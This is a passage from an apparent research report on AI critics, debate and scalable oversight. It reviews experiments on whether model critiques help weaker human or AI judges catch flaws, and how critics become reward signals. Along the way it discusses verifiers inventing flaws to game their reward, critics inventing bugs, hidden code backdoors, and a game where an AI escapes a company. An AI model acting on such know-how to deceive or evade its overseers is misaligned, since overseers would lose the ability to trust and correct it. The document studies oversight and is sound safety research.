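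Suppose that answers are simply right or wrong, and that the generator is right with probability p. Selection matters only when one answer in a pair is right and the other is wrong. If s is the chance of picking the right answer from such a pair, the accuracy after selection is

$$p^2 + 2p(1-p)s$$

If the choice is random, s = 0.5 and the formula gives p, which is G. In an invented example, the generator is right 60% of the time, the discriminator has s = 0.9, and a person using critiques has s = 0.75. Then G is 60%, D is 79.2%, C is 72%, and the discriminator-critique gap is 7.2 points. If the generator were right 95% of the time and both values of s stayed the same, the gap would be 1.4 points, because few pairs would contain one right and one wrong answer. A shrinking gap therefore doesn't by itself show that a critic has become better at explaining what the discriminator detects.

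Saunders and colleagues found that models scored higher on judging answers and on critiquing them than on generating them, except where a model couldn't do the task at all. The gap between judging and critiquing depended on the task.

| Task | What the generator does | What a critique names | D − C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | Summarises one aspect of a passage | Any flaw in the summary | Positive |
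| 3-SAT | Sets true-or-false variables to satisfy a list of conditions | A condition that fails | Positive |
| Addition | Adds two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Negative |
| RACE | Answers several multiple-choice questions about a passage | A wrong answer and the right one | Negative |

A negative gap is possible because C partly reflects help from whoever checks the critique. On Addition, the critic can guess that a digit is wrong, and the guess counts only if the checking program confirms it. The discriminator's score gets no such check. The researchers regard this as a real advantage of keeping a person involved, but it means a negative gap doesn't show that the critic has explained everything the discriminator detects.

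On summarisation, the gap stayed about the same as models became more capable. On most of the artificial tasks, D − C may have fallen with model size, though on RACE it may have risen. Showing people eight critiques of each summary instead of one raised C, but apparently not to the level of D. The researchers concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they don't express as critiques.

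Some of that knowledge may not be about flaws. Saunders and colleagues point out that a discriminator might recognise the style of a writer whose summaries are often poor, and give a low score without detecting any particular mistake. It would then have no flaw to explain. Summarisation also has no answer key, so the measurements rely on raters, who miss a good deal, as the hidden flaws showed.

Jan Leike, a co-author, later called the gap "surprisingly small" in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. His team had struggled to find a clean example of it in toy tasks or in a set of programs they made to look for it. He still found it worrying that the gap doesn't shrink with model size. A small gap is good news about 2022 models, but if it doesn't shrink, developers can't count on larger models to close it.

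D and C are also measures of capability. Both describe how good the generator's answers become after selection, which even a developer with no interest in oversight would want to know. Saunders and colleagues describe best-of-N selection as a way to test a reward signal without training a model on it. If C is well above G, critiques can help a person choose better answers, and for the same reason the person's choices would make a useful reward signal. No result on this scale can show that critics help oversight *more*, because the scale doesn't measure oversight separately from capability. The hidden-flaw experiment measures oversight separately by counting the flaws the overseer catches.

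### Does explaining favour oversight?

The distinction between judging an answer (D) and explaining its flaws (C) suggests a better argument for critics than the general claim that checking is easy. Training a generator requires only D, because a reward signal is a number, but a human overseer needs C to understand what is wrong. If a model already detects flaws that it can't explain, research that teaches it to explain them would help the overseer without changing the reward signal.

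In a 2022 experiment, Saunders and colleagues compared two automatic ways of telling the honest summary from the deliberately misleading one in a pair. The first used the discriminator's score. The second had the model write critiques of each summary and used its own estimate of how helpful the best critique was. The second method improved as the model wrote more critiques, but it never did as well as the discriminator, so a developer who only wanted a score would have done better without the critiques.

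But explanations can help a generator without being turned into a score. In another experiment, models of different sizes revised their summaries in response to their own critiques. Raters tended to prefer the larger models' revised summaries to the originals. They also seemed to prefer these revisions to ones made without a critique, as long as the model first chose the best of several critiques. Small models gained little or nothing.

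This shows that explanations can help generators as well as overseers. The benefit to the generator was modest, though, because it had other ways to improve. With roughly equal computing power, writing eight new summaries and keeping the one with the best discriminator score did about as well as revising from critiques. Writing eight revisions without critiques and keeping the one with the best score seemed to work better still. The same explanation might still be worth more to an overseer, because a person who has missed a flaw often needs more than a discriminator's score, while a generator can often improve using the score alone.

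The argument also assumes that D stays fixed while C rises, which Saunders and colleagues give a reason to doubt. A discriminator trained on people's labels shares their blind spots, but a critic might point out a security vulnerability nobody knew about, in a way people can confirm. The next discriminator could then learn from better labels.

More recent experiments show that a model can judge correctly but explain badly, and that improving explanations tends to improve the judge. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied models that read two answers, list their reasons and pick the better answer. In one case the answers were sets of adverts for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both picked the same set as a human expert. o3's reasons were that the losing adverts were too long and left out the product's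 name. o3-mini's reasons were that the winning adverts had emoji and were labelled "Under 100 Characters". The verdicts would be equally useful as a reward, but o3-mini's reasons would be almost useless to an overseer.

Across 19 models, the best judges gave only about 40% of the reasons that human experts had given, though this measure can undervalue a judge that finds a real flaw the experts missed. When Wang and colleagues trained a judge by rewarding only its verdicts, the share of expert reasons it gave fell from 25% to 21%. Reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% of the total to 62%. When the researchers also rewarded the judge for matching the experts' reasons, it gave 37% of them. Developers who want only a score may therefore end up with worse explanations, and would have to reward good ones separately.

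Rewarding a judge for its reasons also improved its verdicts. The judge rewarded for its reasons averaged 84.6% on two tests of its verdicts, against 80.3% for the judge rewarded for verdicts alone. When each judge was used to train a language model, the model trained with the better explainer scored 69.1% on a creative-writing benchmark and the other scored 62.0%. Explaining, judging and generating all improved together, whereas the argument from silent knowledge needs explaining to improve without the other two. The experiment didn't test whether the better reasons helped people catch more flaws, so it can't show whether oversight or capabilities gained more.

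*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) came closer to improving explanations alone. Its verifier reads a mathematical proof, lists the flaws and gives the proof a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. At first the researchers rewarded the verifier only for giving a score close to an expert's, so it could earn full marks on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing a flaw to justify it. They then trained a second model to check whether the listed flaws were real and justified the score, and added this model's rating to the verifier's reward. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before.

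In the report's terms, C seems to have risen while D stayed the same. The evidence is limited because the second model supplied both the reward and the measurement, so the verifier may partly have learned to produce what that model scores highly. Shao and colleagues also soon used the better analyses in training, by using flaws that passed the second model's check to label new proofs automatically. In the last two rounds of training, these labels entirely replaced the human experts' labels. The verifier learned from them, and its scores were used to train the model that writes proofs.

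The argument is therefore strongest when the discriminator is already accurate and labels are plentiful, because explanations then add little to the reward signal. Developers also have the least need for a person to check individual answers in these cases. On harder tasks, where people can't label answers reliably without help, explanations help both the overseer and whoever trains the next discriminator.

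Anyone testing the argument also has to measure explanations directly. *RealCritic* (2025) shows that an earlier benchmark could count a poor critique as good because its verdict was correct. *Critique-RL* (2025) describes a critic trained in two stages. In one example, the critic could detect the error in a wrong answer after the first stage, but it needed the second stage to also make a suggestion that led to a correct answer.

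Models sometimes mention a flaw while reasoning but leave it out of their answer. *MMPCBench* (2026) tests whether models that work with images and text point out flaws in the material they receive. It compares five models' answers with the reasoning they wrote beforehand. On average, 46% of the problems identified in the reasoning were missing from the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 left out 28% and GLM-4.6V left out 63%, although all five models were about equally good at detecting errors while reasoning. An overseer could recover many of these flaws by reading the reasoning. Saunders and colleagues described a different problem, in which the model may never state the flaw.

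### Generation-verification gaps in newer models

Most recent measurements leave explanations out and compare only generating with judging. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation-verification gap as

$$\text{gap}(f, g) = J(f \text{ filtered by } g) - J(f)$$

where f is the generator, g is the verifier and J is the average quality of the answers. When one model plays both roles, this is essentially D − G. Song and colleagues also used a relative gap, which divides the improvement by the room left for it. This corrects for the fact that a generator that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one point.

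When models were asked for a verdict in certain ways, the relative gap on mathematics problems grew steadily with the computing power used in their initial training. The smallest models mostly gained nothing from checking their own work. On small Sudoku puzzles, checking a finished grid is far easier than filling one in, but only the largest models could check well enough to improve their results. A model with 72 billion parameters solved 8.8% of the puzzles unaided, and filtering its answers added 17 percentage points, while a model with 7 billion gained nothing.

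On trivia questions, the gap was below one point at every model size, but later work suggests that a model can recognize a fact it can't produce. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught models invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it, and when they later trained on other material, they lost the ability to produce it sooner than the ability to confirm it. With enough exposure to a fact, the gap usually closed.

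Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern in commercial models. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 got about half of them right. When given a proposed score, it accepted the correct one 80% of the time and rejected an incorrect one 88% of the time. More reasoning effort didn't close the gap. Part of the difference comes from the format, since random guessing would be right half the time on a yes-or-no question and almost never on an exact score. The researchers also supplied the incorrect scores, whereas the models in the trivia experiment had to judge their own wrong answers, which were already plausible enough for them to generate. That is probably one reason filtering helped so little there.

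A model can also be less reliable at judging facts than at generating them. When Davidson and colleagues replaced an invented fact in the training material with a new one, the models gave the new answer but still confirmed the old one as well. A critic like this would accept an outdated claim that it would not write itself.

Training a generator on its own checked answers can also shrink the gap. Song and colleagues had models check their own answers, trained them on the ones that passed, and repeated the process. The gap almost disappeared within two or three rounds. The models had learned what they could from the checks, so checking again added almost nothing.

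Something similar may have happened in models trained to reason at length. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine benchmarks. They measured verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. If a generator is right 60% of the time and 80% of the answers a verifier accepts are right, the gain is 20 points. The strongest reasoning models in the study, from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek families, gained almost nothing from checking their own answers, while older models gained more.

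The researchers suspected that the reasoning models were already checking themselves while answering. They searched for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of answers from two older model families. The phrases don't prove that the checks worked, but they are consistent with the explanation. If it is right, training has led the generator to do some of the checking that gave the judge its advantage. That counts as a gain in capability, and it means that a second look by the same model would help an overseer less than the 2022 results suggest.

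Verifiers did better on answers from other model families. Lu and colleagues found that the more a verifier's own solutions resembled the generator's, the more often it accepted wrong answers. Training for reasoning made models more likely to accept their own wrong answers but better at checking other families' answers. Gains were also larger on mathematics and logic puzzles than on factual questions, which fits the finding on trivia.

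A model's approval of its own work also does not show that the work is right. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models to produce something with a certain property and then to judge whether it had that property. For example, a model would rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" was correct, and then often fail to choose that option. On medical cases, the more consistent models were more likely to repeat mistakes that doctors had identified. A generator and critic that share a misunderstanding will agree with each other, so an overseer will see the same approval as if the work were correct.

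A model that is good at solving problems isn't necessarily good at judging solutions. Lu and colleagues found that models that solved more problems were generally more accurate verifiers too. On advanced mathematical proofs, however, *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) reports that models that were better at writing proofs were not consistently better at checking them. An overseer therefore can't choose a critic just by picking the model that writes the best proofs.

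Song and colleagues found that stronger verifiers produced larger gains with the same generator, while stronger generators reduced the gains from the same verifier because their mistakes were harder to detect. Using a small model to check a larger one sometimes brought no improvement, which is the most troubling of these results for a weak overseer. However, these verifiers worked alone and gave only scores, whereas a critic can give a weak judge a specific flaw to confirm.

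## Whether critiques help a weaker judge supervise a stronger system

The safety case for critics assumes that their critiques can help a weaker overseer find flaws. Even an excellent critic could fail to help if the overseer ignores its correct critiques or believes its false ones. Researchers can test the assumption by comparing an overseer's verdicts with and without critiques. Saunders and colleagues found that critiques helped people find more flaws in summaries. Later experiments have used harder tasks and stronger models, and some have replaced the human overseer with a weaker AI model.

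### CriticGPT and human reviewers

The 2024 CriticGPT experiments tested critiques of code. McAleese and colleagues needed programs with known flaws, so they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. In one example, a function that should make n separate empty lists returns the same list n times, so adding an item to one list adds it to all of them. Contractors described each bug as if they had caught it in code review, then checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts.

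The raters knew where the inserted bugs were, so they could tell whether a critique had found them, even if they might have overlooked those bugs themselves. Raters agreed with each other more when there was a known bug. Critics trained without the inserted bugs did much worse.

McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with contractors from the group that rated ChatGPT's answers. These contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on a critique. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs, and 63% of the time on errors that ChatGPT had made by itself. The second figure is closer to ordinary use, although a person had already caught each of those errors, so they were probably easier to catch than average. The researchers thought the contractors did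 worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and partly because they sometimes didn't know the software library involved. They had no doubt that some people could write better critiques than the model.

CriticGPT also invented bugs, less often than ChatGPT did but much more often than people. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug and also more likely to include a false one. To control this trade-off, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques for each answer and kept the one with the highest value of

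$$r + \lambda h$$

where r is the reward model's score for the critique, h is the number of passages it comments on, and λ sets how strongly the search favours longer critiques. They didn't know which value of λ would be best for people rating answers.

Other contractors started their reviews from CriticGPT's comments, often deleting some but rarely adding any. Their reviews were more thorough than those of contractors working alone. They were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own critiques, but had fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. The contractors therefore helped mainly by filtering out false claims, which is the overseer's job in the argument for critics.

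McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a rater had called flawless. Most of it wasn't code. When the critic named a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view, and in 24% of these cases decided that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Contractors who re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates the critic's advantage, because the 24% covers only answers that it had picked out. Still, the critic found hundreds of errors in the training data.

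Some of those contractors may have just agreed with the critique they were shown. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) describes a company's review of AI-generated video adverts. Without AI findings on screen, reviewers marked the product as wrong in 26% of scenes on average. With the findings, a majority of the five reviewers marked it as wrong in 58% of the same scenes. These figures aren't directly comparable, because one is an average and the other counts majority votes, and they don't show how many of the extra marks were correct. The reviewers may have noticed more or deferred to the AI.

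A trial with an answer key gives better evidence. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students decided whether debt-collection cases met a list of legal requirements. The defendants hadn't responded, and the cases averaged about 55 pages. Some students had an AI assistant that gave a verdict on each requirement and highlighted the passages supporting it. They were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster than students without the assistant. The gains were largest for requirements that involved searching through many documents, where the assistant cut errors by up to 62%.

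People had prepared these court filings, so the trial didn't test oversight of AI output. But the assistant acted as a critic, and its citations let the students check its claims. Worledge and colleagues chose this design because earlier research had found that free-form explanations can make people rely more on wrong AI advice, and that checkable evidence can reduce this problem.

### Critiquing the critique

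Some critiques are too difficult for the overseer to judge. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) proposed having a reviewer critique the critiques. They expected this to be easier than writing the original critiques, because the earlier reviewers have already identified the steps that matter. If so, a person could add layers of critique until the task was easy enough for them.

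Wen and colleagues first tested the idea with people on multiple-choice exams. Two people answered a question and explained their reasoning. Another person read both answers and wrote a critique, which included their own answer to the question. Someone else then read two critiques, along with the original answers, and answered the question. Because each layer uses the work of the previous ones, they also compared this process with a majority vote that took about the same total effort.

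| Exam | One answer | One critique | Majority vote of critiques | Critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
| School mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 84.9% | 85.9% |

The methods in the last two columns take about equal effort. People were more accurate with each added layer, but most of the gain from critiquing critiques disappears when it is compared with a vote among several critiques. The extra layer added four points in mathematics, under three on the visual puzzles, and about one point or less on the other exams. Each exam had 64 questions, so one question is 1.6 points. The results are encouraging for mathematics but don't show that critiquing a critique is easier in general.

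Wen and colleagues then had people judge the work of two AI models, Qwen2.5-7B and the larger Qwen2.5-72B, on exams where the models did better than the people.

| Exam and model | Person alone | Model alone | Person judging the model's answers | Person judging its critiques | Person judging its critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 43.8% | 46.1% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
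| Mathematics, 72B | 43.8% | 63.3% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, 7B | 34.4% | 52.3% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, 72B | 34.4% | 65.6% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

People became much more accurate after reading the models' work, but they could have achieved most of this gain by copying the models' answers. On the English exam, people rose from 34.4% to 67.2% after reading the larger model's answers, while the model alone scored 65.6%. In most cases the human judge scored a few points higher than the model alone. The final layer made people less accurate in three of the four cases. The researchers had also removed questions that a model always got right or always got wrong, and an overseer most needs to disagree with a model on the questions it always gets wrong.

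AI models did worse as critics of their own answers. Averaged over several datasets, their critiques and critiques of critiques mostly failed to improve on their first answers. When Qwen2.5-14B compared two wrong answers, it found the right answer only 1.1% of the time. When one was right and the other wrong, it succeeded 55.5% of the time, little better than picking at random. These were small models from 2024, so their failures are weak evidence about what current models can do.

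### When a critic helps a weaker AI judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested more recent models. A generator answers a competitive programming problem or a logic puzzle from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. A second copy of the same model acts as the critic, decides whether it agrees with the answer, and argues for its view. A weaker model then judges whether the answer is correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the generator defends its answer and there is no critic. The judge always sees the whole problem and the answer, so the critic can help only with checking the answer.

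The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1. For each verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", they calculated

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

where P is the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that are right, and R is the share of answers of that kind that the judge identifies. Macro-F1 is the average of the two. A judge who accepts everything scores badly on it, even if most of the answers are right.

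| Generator and critic | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy | Judge checked claims in consultancy | Judge checked claims in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
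| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped in three pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. Where it helped, the main benefit was that judges accepted 7 to 10 points fewer of the wrong answers, while the share of right answers they rejected stayed about the same. The size of the gain depended partly on the judge's instructions. With a simpler prompt, the first pairing's gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, because that prompt improved the judge's performance without a critic.

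The stronger model had a generation-verification gap in all five pairings, but the critic helped the judge in only three, so the gap alone wasn't enough to make the critic useful. In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the other two, it was about as good at this as the judge alone, so it had little to add.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, the same researchers' informal account, describes a case where the critic helped. The task was to build a tree of n connected nodes in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to s. (A node's subtree is that node and everything below it.) The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, which occurs when every other node is directly below the root, because the root's subtree then has size n and the other n − 1 subtrees each have size 1. But the generator's program rejected a request only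 if s was less than n. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the correct minimum and gave a failing case. The judge then worked out the minimum for itself and tried n = 3 and s = 3. It rejected the program because the program accepted this request, even though the smallest possible total is 5.

In another case, a program gave the right output for every n of 1 or more but the wrong output for n = 0, and the critic correctly pointed this out. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, made a table of checks that included a special rule for n = 0, which the program did not have, and confidently dismissed the objection. The critique contained everything the judge needed, and running the program once with n = 0 would have shown that the critic was right.

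The last two columns of the table show how often judges tested claims for themselves when they reached a correct verdict. The two unsuccessful judges checked much less after seeing a critique. They tended to summarise the critic's view as testimony, whereas the successful judges tested it. The critics in the unsuccessful pairings also had no advantage over the judge, so the experiment can't show whether that or the reduced checking mattered more. It also covered only five pairings.

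In the successful pairings, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's, so a judge who copied the critic's verdicts would have scored about the same. Checking those verdicts matters more when the critic may be wrong or deceptive. The critics in this experiment had no particular incentive to mislead anyone, so the results don't show how well checking would protect a weak judge from a deceptive critic.

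Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. When the researchers removed all later replies, the judges' scores barely changed, and in the successful pairings 94–99% of their verdicts stayed the same. Further argument adds little once a judge has tested a specific objection, and it doesn't help a judge who won't test one. For labelling code and logic answers, Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest having an independent critic check each answer once, which takes less computation than a full debate.

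One message may not be enough for other judges and tasks. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that an extra reply from the generator helped more when the researchers weakened the judge. With this reply, the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the standard judge was without it. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), human judges answered questions about stories they couldn't read, and 25% of their mistakes in debates involved stopping after a single round. Those judges needed the debaters to bring out evidence, while the judges of code and puzzles could already see all the material.

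### Debates with human judges

Two experiments in 2026 had people judge debates between AI systems. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people across several set-ups for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological topic, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, then read an exchange and chose again. In debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for a different statement. In consultancies, a single copy argued for one statement, which could be true or false, and answered the participant's questions.

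Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%, after a consultancy. An opponent therefore seems to help people who can't easily judge a claim on their own. But the debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve, and 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Judges' confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy, since 75% of those who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right, but only 28% of the judges were that confident.

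AI judges had mixed results on the same material. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 also seemed to get worse. The researchers suggest that debate may work best when the debaters are somewhat more capable than the judge, because they have little to teach a judge of similar ability and a much weaker judge can't evaluate their arguments. They treat this as tentative because they didn't vary the ability gap directly, and human judges don't fit the pattern neatly.

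Persuasive writing can also influence people whether or not it supports the truth. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read AI-written debates about detective stories and decided which of two suspects was guilty. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to be longer, use more jargon, contain logical fallacies or rely on a strong first impression. On average, these changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, regardless of which side was right. The researchers kept only rewrites that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so the effect might be smaller in ordinary debates.

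Speaking order mattered even more. People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Among people who explained their verdicts, those who cited physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. More careful readers may be more likely to mention evidence, so telling people to look for it might not produce the same improvement. But the result fits the findings on code, where the most useful critiques gave the judge something specific to check.

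### As the system gets further ahead

These experiments mostly test an overseer against one or a few stronger systems. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how an overseer's chances change as the gap in ability grows. They set up games between an overseer and an opponent that tries to defeat oversight, and rated models in both roles with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. An overseer rated E_G beats an opponent rated E_H with probability

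$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent has a 50% chance of winning, and one rated 400 points lower has about a 9% chance. A model's rating in a game can differ from its general ability. The researchers measured general ability by a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers, and fitted lines to show how performance in each role changed with it.

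Against an opponent 400 points ahead in general ability, the estimated chance of successful oversight was 10.0% in Backdoor Code, where the opponent hides a malfunction in a program and the overseer has to spot that something is wrong. It was 13.5% in Mafia, where a group has to identify a secret enemy, and 9.4% in a war game in which an AI tries to escape from a company. It was 51.7% in debates, where a judge who picked a side at random would be right 50% of the time. The chances generally fell further as the gap widened.

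These estimates already assume the most favourable number of steps in nested oversight, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose that ability in a game rises point for point with general ability, and that the strongest model is 400 points ahead of the first overseer in both. Overseeing it directly has a 9.1% chance of success. With two steps of 200 points, each step has a 24% chance, so both succeed only 5.8% of the time.

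Nested oversight works better if the game favours the overseer. If an overseer could match an opponent 400 points above it in general ability, direct oversight would succeed half the time. Splitting that gap into two 200-point steps would give each step a 76% chance of success, for a combined 58%. Critics could help by making the game easier for the overseer, but the improvement would have to be large. An overseer at a 400-point disadvantage in the game would need a critic that raised its rating by 400 points just to have an even chance.

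The estimates are uncertain because they depend on the fitted lines and on models playing assigned roles. In the Backdoor Code games that models actually played, even the strongest opponents didn't clearly win more than half of their games against the weakest overseers. Stronger opponents did better mainly because more of their backdoors worked, and those that worked were no harder to spot than weaker opponents' working backdoors. The decline in oversight is therefore a projection to more capable opponents and larger gaps between opponent and overseer. None of these games measured how much a critic would add.

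### Three conditions and the cost of false alarms

A critique can help a weaker judge if it contains information the judge lacks but can confirm. The benefit also depends on how many false alarms the judge has to deal with.

Suppose that 20 out of 100 answers are flawed, and that a judge working alone catches 8 of them without rejecting any sound answers. A critic correctly identifies flaws in 16 of the 20, but also objects to 16 of the 80 sound answers. A judge who accepts every objection rejects 16 flawed answers and 16 sound ones. A judge who checks each objection, and is right three-quarters of the time whether the objection is true or false, rejects 12 flawed answers and 4 sound ones. Both catch more flaws than the judge working alone, but the judge who checks keeps 12 of the 16 sound answers that the critic objected to.

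Now suppose the generator improves until only two answers in 100 are flawed, while the critic's error rates stay the same. The critic still objects to about 20 sound answers, so the judge has to check about 21 objections to find one or two real flaws. The critic therefore has to raise fewer false alarms as the generator improves, or checking its critiques may stop being worth the judge's time.

This may partly explain CriticGPT's results on "flawless" answers, where about three-quarters of its objections led to no serious correction. A rater had already approved those answers, so fewer of them had serious problems. By contrast, the critics that Elasky and colleagues tested more often approved wrong answers than invented objections to right ones, which probably helps explain why their judges could accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones.

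Elasky and colleagues recommend testing a critic on a small set of answers before relying on it. Developers would measure whether the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong, and read some of the judge's responses to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims. But the measurement requires knowing which answers are right. For research plans and other work that people can't judge well, developers would have to work out the right answers first or rely on results from easier tasks.

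## How a critic becomes a reward signal

A critic that helps a weak judge tell right answers from wrong ones might also supply the scores for training the generator. The counterargument assumes that such a critic is a reward signal and that developers will use it as one. Both assumptions have good support, but researchers who have improved generators this way mostly trained or checked their critics against something more reliable, such as an answer key or a real test.

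### From a verdict to a training environment

Reinforcement learning needs tasks for a model to attempt and a way to score the attempts. Developers can usually find plenty of tasks, but they often lack a way to score the attempts. This is why Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, treats the ability to check solutions as equivalent to the ability to build a training environment.

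A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), shows how a verdict becomes a change in the generator. The generator writes several answers to the same task, and the verifier gives each one a score r. The training program then calculates each answer's advantage, which measures how far its score is above or below the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

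Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the verifier accepts one answer out of four, the accepted answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. Nobody has to write a correct answer or explain how to find one. But the generator has to succeed occasionally, because if all four answers fail, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from the task.

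According to Wei's "verifier's law", the ease of training a model on a task is proportional to how well the task meets five conditions: people agree on what a good solution is, each solution can be checked quickly, many can be checked at once, the checks have little noise, and the reward is continuous, so it can rank solutions.

Wei's explanation is that a model trained under these conditions can take many steps and learn a lot from each. As evidence, he points out that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he also says that hard-to-verify benchmarks would have difficulty becoming popular. The benchmark record therefore includes few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison and can't show that ease of training is *proportional* to verifiability, so the law is better read as a rule of thumb.

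Some ideas are easy to propose but hard to check. A new diet, for example, can take years to test. Other tasks become easy to check after some work in advance, such as writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests. Training a critic is also work of this kind, because experts label a limited number of answers and the critic can then check any number of new ones without them.

A critic's verdicts are noisier than an answer key, but a noisy reward can still push a generator in the right direction. Suppose that the generator is right with probability p, and that the critic approves right answers with probability t and wrong answers with probability f. If an approved answer earns a reward of 1, the average reward is

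$$pt + (1-p)f = f + p(t-f)$$

Suppose a generator gives the right answer with probability p and receives a reward of 1 whenever the critic approves its answer. If the critic approves right answers at a higher rate (t) than wrong ones (f), the generator's average reward rises as it is right more often. With a perfect checker, raising p by 10 percentage points raises the average reward by 0.1. With a critic that approves 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, the same improvement raises it by 0.03. Training then needs more attempts, which is often practical for a developer. This calculation assumes that every wrong answer is equally likely to fool the critic. If some wrong answers are more likely to fool it, the generator can also increase its reward by writing more of them, which leads to over-optimisation.

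### Selecting and revising answers

The simplest use of a critic's verdicts is to select among answers. *Verify Less, Evolve More* does this to reduce testing, since each test of a change to a machine-learning program requires training and evaluating a model. In one experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro proposed 16 changes at a time, a critic ranked them, and the researchers tested only the top-ranked one. Each method had 30 tests per task. The final programs scored an average of 41.5 with the smaller of two trained critics, 39.9 when Gemini itself chose which change to test, and 38.8 without a critic.

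Once a developer trains the generator on the answers a critic selected, the critic's choices become a training signal. Song and colleagues did this with answers that had passed a model's own checks.

A critique can also tell the generator what to fix. *Critique-RL* trained critics for mathematics problems and kept the generator unchanged. When the critics were rewarded based on whether the revised answer was correct, they became too cautious. They seldom led the generator to spoil a correct answer, but they didn't get much better at helping it repair wrong ones. When correcting a wrong answer earned the largest reward, the critics pushed for too many changes, and the generator spoiled more correct answers.

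In both cases, the critics hadn't become reliably better at judging the original answer, so the researchers rewarded correct verdicts first. In a second stage, they added the reward for successful revisions and kept rewarding correct verdicts so that the critic wouldn't lose its ability to judge answers.

After revising its answers, a generator with 3 billion parameters reached 44.2% accuracy on the MATH benchmark with a critic trained only to imitate example critiques, and 48.6% with the fully trained critic. The critic's verdicts improved much more, from 66.5% to 82.8% correct. *Critique-RL* presents the generator's gains as evidence that critics are effective for scalable oversight. More accurate verdicts would probably help an overseer, but the experiment didn't include one.

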